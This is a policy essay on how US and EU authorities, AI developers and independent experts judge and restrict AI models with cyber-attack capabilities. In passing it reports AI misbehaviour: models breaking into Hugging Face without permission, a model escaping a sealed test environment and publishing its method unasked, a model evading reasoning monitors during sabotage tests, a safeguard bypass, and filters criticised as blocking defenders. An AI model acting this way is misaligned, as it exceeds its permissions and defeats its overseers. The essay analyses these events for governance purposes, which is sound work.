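In mid-July, the government seemed likely to make its rules public. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that the restrictions on Anthropic were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether the administration would establish public guidelines for the industry, he answered, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

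Three weeks later the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not release it. An official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies saw the final document at a meeting in early August, where officials did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios reported that some companies were still working largely from memory in September.

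The public therefore knows only what people who were briefed have disclosed. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies share the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan suggests, it would address a real problem, because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

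Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. Neither reason is very convincing, because the White House treats the framework as unclassified, and agencies often publish draft rules so that outsiders can find mistakes.

The classified benchmark is easier to defend. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so stay below the threshold. If the test drew on the NSA's own hacking methods or on unpatched flaws, publishing it would also help attackers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the framework, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works.

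Chilson's distinction answers much of the complaint about secrecy. The Next Web objects that secret thresholds create a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge, and Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what would get a model into trouble. Officials could publish who conducts the review, how long it lasts, what kinds of ability count and what a developer learns about the result, without revealing any test questions. But a developer still couldn't show that the test was badly designed unless somebody outside the agency that wrote it could see it.

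The exemption for open-weight models is another problem. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), argues that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose makers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. He is right, and the government has other ways to restrict their use in the United States. But American developers could submit an open model before publishing its weights, so his argument doesn't explain why they are exempt. Officials told companies in August that they might add open models later.

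### GPT-5.6, a restriction by request

While Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Fable 5, the administration took a gentler approach with OpenAI. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

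OpenAI's own assessment, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was less alarming. The company reported that the strongest version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. The model therefore fell short of "Critical", OpenAI's threshold for the most serious cyber danger. OpenAI added that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

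The limited release began on 26 June. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration approved customers case by case and believed the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model. The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

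OpenAI went along with the request because it considered this the fastest route to a broad release. It wanted a repeatable process and did not want such a process as this to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and network defenders. The company has a commercial interest in faster releases, but its point about defenders is sound, because even a well-intentioned defender gets no help from the model without being on the approved list.

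The request did much less damage than the order against Anthropic. Nobody lost a tool they already depended on, and the limited release lasted 13 days, while Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks. The request also gave officials time to examine the model before the public had it, when a review is most useful.

It is harder to judge how freely OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress argues that the company must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, and a person familiar with the June events told Axios that they amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House. But OpenAI had begun working with officials on this release before Anthropic switched off its models. Pressure and willingness probably both played a part. A request backed by a recent example of force can be hard to refuse, and it is harder to contest than an order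 because officials need not state their reasons or cite a legal power.

Sacks has criticised routine licensing. In August he accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026), a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. He could consistently support emergency action while opposing a permanent licensing office. But by August the administration had already restricted one company's models and asked another to hold back, without the known rules that a driving test has.

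### Unequal treatment

Ten days after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. It scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that OpenAI was expanding its partnerships in South Korea, Japan and Europe while Anthropic needed a licence to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign user. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says the technique behind the order also worked on GPT-5.5, which faced no controls.

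The CyberGym scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The benchmark tests known flaws, so it may not measure what alarmed officials about Mythos, which was its ability to find unknown flaws and combine them into an attack. The government could also have had classified results that showed a larger gap between the two models. Reviews also spread to other companies, which makes simple favouritism less likely. Officials held back GPT-5.6 soon afterwards, and in July Google gave the government early access to its own cyber model.

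Lutnick's decision to restrict Mythos 5 along with Fable 5 is harder to explain, because Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners and the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Suspicions about who had access to Mythos might justify the Mythos restriction, but officials did not give Anthropic that explanation.

Some officials complained of Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and one said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

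A developer's conduct can justify an order instead of a request, since officials have less need to compel a company that cooperates, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the model is. The administration mixed the two issues, and because it published neither its test results nor its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it treated the companies differently because of their models, their conduct or their politics. The secrecy also leaves the administration unable to prove that it was fair.

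### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

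The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

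External auditors could reduce the problem of a developer rating its own model, though less so if the developer can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The auditors may also do little to examine bypasses, in which a person tricks a model into helping with an attack. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the controls as a way to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That fits the Hugging Face break-in, where the models acted without permission, better than it fits a bypass. Even if an auditor examined a disputed bypass, the published commitments would not require the developer or the Commerce Department to accept its finding.

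## The case for letting the developer decide

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when a model's hacking ability was too dangerous. The case for leaving the decision with them is that they know their models best, can respond fastest, and have held models back without being asked. Many security specialists add that government restrictions take tools away from defenders while attackers use other models.

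Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two companies most involved, wants to make the final decision. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release under a process set out in law. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, says that third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to test models before release. It is easier to defend the more modest position that officials should start from the developer's assessment and need good evidence to override it.

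### What a developer can see and do

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for testing such a version, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. The framework also treats any one round of tests as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after its release. Under the June executive order, an agency gets up to 30 days with a model, while the developer can keep testing for as long as it likes.

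Developers can also restrict a model's use more precisely than a government order can. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes making the company's model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky, while other customers carry on as before. Lutnick's order, by contrast, ended up cutting off every user of Fable 5.

A developer can switch off a model within hours, but fixing the problem may take longer. Anthropic switched off both models less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, but took 18 days to announce a filter that blocked Amazon's technique. It may have had the filter ready earlier and spent the rest of that time negotiating.

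Developers can miss misuse too. After two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the training and test runs in which its models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out stricter rules. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government agency outside the company could hardly react that fast, but OpenAI adopted these rules only after the Hugging Face break-in.

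### The open letter

Two days after the order against Anthropic, a group of security specialists wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross asking them to lift it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", according to SC Media. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 people had signed by the next day, including employees of Nvidia, Google and the security company Sophos. The number later rose to nearly 150.

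The signers conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but wrote that they "are not uniquely good", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They argued that other American and Chinese models could do what had alarmed officials, so restricting Fable 5 would barely slow attackers but would deprive defenders of a good tool during a race to fix flaws. Stamos called this "absolutely foolish" in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

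One problem with this argument is that if other models can do the same work, defenders can switch to them too. The signers could reply that switching is harder for defenders, since a bank has to approve a new tool before its staff can use it and may not be willing to show its code to a Chinese model. The chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks similarly told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. Still, GPT-5.5 remained available to American banks throughout, so losing Fable 5 for less than three weeks probably did them only moderate harm.

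The signers had a better argument about precedent. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports a fear that developers will remove useful defensive abilities from their models to avoid being punished for them. Moussouris thinks something like this has begun. She writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that every American model is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She compares this to the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers exploited.

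But Moussouris is also criticising Anthropic, which designed the new filter. The open letter also criticises Anthropic, describing the filters that Fable 5 had at launch, before any government order, as a "source of humor" among security workers. These specialists object to excessive restrictions whoever imposes them. They agree with Anthropic that the bypass was harmless, but their complaints about its filters give little reason to let Anthropic decide what defenders may do.

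### How companies rate cyber danger

OpenAI's framework has two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. The Critical level involves zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- with the right tools, it can find such flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
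- given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a model it rates High, and also during development for one it rates Critical, since a Critical model could do serious damage without being released. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that shut down one hospital could be a disaster for its patients and still fall far below that threshold.

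OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Of its four thresholds, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one covers the automation of research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its release plans can go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are risky anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current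 on 2 December.

Google DeepMind's threshold, which Jackson and colleagues recorded, is based on uplift and expected harm, so applying it requires a judgement about attackers and consequences. OpenAI's Critical level largely does not require that judgement.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability even though the company had no cyber threshold. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's large increase in capabilities had led the company "not to make it generally available". Davies reports in *Why Anthropic’s most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous* that the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, in a way that would let an attacker take full control of a machine. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used where security matters most,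 that could let someone crash any computer running it.

In another test, Mythos Preview was asked to escape a sealed environment and send a message. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

Project Glasswing started with 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies such dangers, expected rivals to need between six and 18 months to release a similar model. Less than three months later, the US government thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was in the same class. Withholding the model gave defenders a head start, but a shorter one than Graham had expected.

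Anthropic always meant to offer models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards. It did so in June with Fable 5, about two months after the first announcement, and the dispute with the government followed within days. By October, security professionals could apply to use a newer version, Mythos 5.1, through a vetting scheme described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its publicly available models still blocked most cyber work. Anthropic was still restricting these abilities voluntarily more than three months after the Commerce Department lifted its controls.

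### Astra

OpenAI handled Astra similarly but made more of its reasoning public. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first such slowdown over cyber risk.

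Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that were not part of the test. Working with human experts, OpenAI then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

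OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. It justified the release by saying that its safeguards had improved enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It warned that the new checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

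One finding supported more caution. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but a cautious official could have asked for another month because of it.

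These two cases make developers' judgements more credible. The public would learn nothing from a company that called every model safe, and Anthropic's claim in June that the bypass was minor carries more weight because in April it had called its own model too dangerous to release. However, in both cases the developer chose when to restrict the model and when to lift the restrictions, so the cases are weaker evidence of how a developer behaves when somebody else is more worried than it is, as in June.

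### Money and alarm

The most obvious objection is that the people who make these decisions also answer for the company's revenue. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the two people who decide, and at OpenAI, leadership can overrule the safety group. The safety staff's jobs may also be insecure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra warning. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

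Defenders of the companies can point to the sacrifices that caution has required. OpenAI writes that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. These sacrifices are real, though the company itself reported them, and they are much smaller than giving up a product. OpenAI released Astra within a month, and Anthropic was selling a public version of Mythos within about two.

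There is also some evidence against the suspicion that companies raise alarms as advertising. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report in The Information that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe. They would have had little reason to complain if they thought such talk helped sales. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

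Investors may be wrong about what attracts customers, so this doesn't settle the question of motive. But an official can often check a claim of danger without knowing the motive behind it. OpenBSD's maintainers can tell whether a flaw that Mythos Preview reported is real. The maintainers of the software in which Astra found two new flaws can do the same, and OpenAI said it was disclosing the flaws to them. A claim that a model is safe is harder to check, because a tester who finds no danger may not have looked hard enough.

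### Promises that companies can rewrite

A developer can also change its own rules. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

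Anthropic argued for changing its policy on the grounds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument is serious, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it made the change. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

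Anthropic's policy still contains some promises to delay. For instance, if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead over its competitors, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But the policy defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that was exceptional only at hacking would not count.

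OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much room a company has to interpret its own safety rules, even without rewording them. Its 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, the company still described an update as future work. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but smaller-scale work on Astra continued. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the security rules it introduced in August were the safeguards the framework required, but it had written that requirement itself, and it also interpreted it and decided whether it had complied.

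Companies can be careful without a binding promise. Johnson reports that when Amodei delayed Anthropic's latest model by six weeks in November, he said he could delay it further if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy required the delay. But a hospital or a government can't rely on a developer to make the same choice next time, when a rival may be about to overtake it. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise is a good argument for rules that bind every developer at once.

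### No common threshold

Companies' ratings are also hard to compare. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would have required a delay if the company had built Astra. If OpenAI had built Mythos Preview, its safety group would have had to decide whether to rate the model High or Critical, and the answer isn't obvious from what Anthropic published. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

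Some variety in testing is useful while the science is young, because a company with a different test may notice a danger that others have missed. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are working with industry partners on a common rating for jailbreaks. Such a rating would help with disputes like the one over Fable 5, but it would not establish how capable a model must be before its developer should hold it back. Until developers agree on that, an official who deferred to them would apply a different standard to each company's models, and could restrict the less dangerous of two models because its developer was more cautious.

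## The case for an independent judge

A tenant and a landlord who disagree about whether a boiler is safe can call in an inspector, but Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no independent judge to turn to in June 2026. Each side had a reason to prefer one answer. Even if both judged the bypass honestly, outsiders such as the British hospitals piloting the model had no good way to tell whether they had.

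People who want an independent judge have different bodies in mind. Some want Congress to create a regulator. The European Union already has one, the European Commission, which has legal powers over advanced models. Others would rely on expert testers, who can report what they find but can't order anyone to act on it.

Independent experts can settle only part of the dispute. They can establish whether a bypass gives attackers something new. But how much risk the public should accept in return for better defensive tools is a political choice, and technical expertise gives them no greater claim than anyone else to make it.

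### A regulator created by Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, favours more scrutiny of AI but criticised the June order. He told CyberScoop that restricting exports of such models may sometimes be right, but only under "a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules and consistent standards". He also questioned the administration's motives, because it had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. He called on Congress to pass a law on how the government tests and approves the most advanced models.

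On 3 August Warner and four other Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, they asked how officials would classify a model as a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could have answered all four questions without revealing the secret test, but they kept the framework private, so the public still doesn't know whether developers can appeal.

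Three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December, would give these decisions to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Under each, the regulator would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In that version, most of the evidence would come from developers and their auditors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (documents that describe a model and how it was tested), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with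 duties that depend on the developer's size. The government could suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator that wanted to block a model would have to argue each case without a fixed standard.

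Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Act would have prevented the argument over whether officials had approved Fable 5. But Amazon's researchers found the bypass after the release, and approval before release doesn't settle whether a later discovery is serious enough to revoke it.

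The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at Anthropic could have repeated Amazon's test and read the output before anyone called the White House. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, so a court could judge the danger after the harm. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

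The value of an appeal depends on when the regulator steps in. A developer waiting for a licence loses potential sales, but may be able to tolerate a two-month appeal. If the regulator suspends a model that people already use, customers start leaving within days, and some won't return even if the developer wins.

An appeal also does little good if it goes back to the department that made the decision. All three proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the long draft that FRONTIER grew from, which would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director. A director who thought the bypass was harmless would have had to contradict the secretary who had just restricted the model over it and who could choose the next director. A fixed term and a duty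 to publish findings would make it easier for the director to disagree.

Companies can also influence a regulator before it exists. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had asked all summer for a fair process set out in law. It may have been sincere and still have drafted a process it expected to win.

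Congress would also have to choose who does the testing. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he supports "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That accountability is essential if developers may choose their own verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing advanced AI, suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since only about five companies build such models.

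### What the European Commission can already do

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools. Lawmakers added rules for them late, after what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as a scramble to adapt the law to generative AI. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious harm across the Union. The Act's preamble gives offensive cyber capabilities as an example of such a risk.

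The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these tests, it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then request that the developer comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

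The Commission selects a scientific panel to advise it, whose members must be experts independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send a formal alert, and the Commission may then investigate. Panel members can also help test a model, but they can't decide what happens to it.

Developers have more procedural rights under these rules than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the measure. Lutnick's June letter, which Anthropic said contained no specifics, would probably not have met the European requirement to state exact grounds.

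The standard of evidence is less reassuring. The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act doesn't expressly attach that condition to withdrawing a model, the harsher measure, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

The European Commission would be an outsider in a dispute between Anthropic and Washington. But when the Commission itself restricts a model, it investigates, prosecutes and makes the first ruling, so the independent judge is the EU's court system. A developer can ask the courts to annul a binding decision, and they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it, so a developer could lose months of sales before winning. The Commission also can't restore a model that another government has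 switched off, which is how European users lost access to Fable 5.

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, following the break-ins by both companies' models.

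Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the tests that led to those break-ins, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The break-in reached Hugging Face's real servers, but nobody at OpenAI intended it. The argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one already on sale in Europe, and at least one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If the exemption does cover the incident, the Commission can't act on some of the most dangerous models until their developers decide to sell them.

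### Testers who can't give orders

Expert assessors avoid some of these legal problems because they only report what they find. Three of the best known are Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI, and METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models.

| | AI Security Institute | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | British government | US government, through the Commerce Department | Donations; it says it takes no payment from developers for evaluations |
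| Access | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers; six staff have employee-like access at Anthropic |
| Publishing | Publishes many of its findings, but holds back sensitive details | Officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing evaluations | Publishes its own reports; Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions |

CAISI's own account could have been valuable in June, but the public learned of its favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. Testers who can't publish their findings may inform the government's decision, but they give everyone else little reason to trust it.

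METR is freer to publish, but it still depends on companies for much of its evidence. In November it estimated how quickly Anthropic's AI research was speeding up, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could see METR's conclusion but had to trust its reasoning. Anthropic said publishing the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but Anthropic was also the company whose conduct METR was assessing.

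All three organisations need developers' cooperation to test closed models in depth. Testers know that a developer could respond to a harsh report by offering less access next time. A legal right of access, such as the Commission's, would remove some of that pressure.

### The cryptography panel

In November 2026 a group of outside experts assessed the possible danger from new results on lattice cryptography that unreleased Claude models had produced. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading replacement for the encryption that future quantum computers may break. NIST has based two standards on it, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

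Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of these cryptographers belonged to a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity and include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Phong Nguyen of Inria in Paris.

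Kanchwala's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* reports that a security researcher at Anthropic helped publicise the group but stressed that it was "not an Anthropic group". It also relays CyberScoop's observation that the group's website didn't explain how the group would select cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The cryptographers didn't publish any question that Anthropic had asked them to answer, and wrote only that the company had shared its results with several of them.

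They published their verdict on 30 November, 14 days after receiving the drafts and the same day Anthropic released its papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concentrates on a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in both standards. Such a lattice consists of *k* blocks, each of size *n*. For a fixed number of blocks, the attack takes a quasi-polynomial number of steps, roughly *n*^(*c* log *n*), where *c* is a constant. As *n* grows, this number rises much more slowly than for an exponential attack, which takes about 2^*n* steps.

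In a simplified example with *c* = 1 and base-2 logarithms, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 increases the quasi-polynomial attack from 2^64 steps to 2^81, and the exponential one from 2^256 to 2^512. A quasi-polynomial attack would therefore be alarming if designers relied on larger blocks to keep their systems safe.

But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. With more blocks, the new attack also needs much more computation, because *c* grows with *k*. The cryptographers calculated that, even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation, but still far more than anyone can perform.

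The group therefore concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. It expected the attack to be improved soon but didn't know whether that would matter in practice. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application could support, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack.

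Because Anthropic published the papers, people outside the group could check this verdict. A day later, Ryan (2026) reached the same main conclusion for the security company Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards, and it told organisations to move to them faster. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the statement for giving no technical details, and the cryptographers' assessment of the lattice results was indeed much more useful than NIST's.

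Experts with no stake in the answer are hard to find. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, one of the panel's 21 members, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He has a professional interest in their survival, but he also understands them better than almost anyone. Excluding everyone in his position would make the panel less competent. It is better to disclose such interests, include members who have built their careers on attacking these systems, and publish enough for outsiders to find mistakes.

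This case was also easier than the one in June. Anthropic itself thought the attack posed no practical threat, NIST didn't want to restrict anything, and the main question was mathematical. The cryptographers didn't have to tell a government that it was wrong or a company that it must give up revenue. Their work is good evidence that independent experts can quickly establish what an attack can do and how it compares with older ones, but much weaker evidence that the losing side would accept their answer.

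### Findings that experts can't discuss

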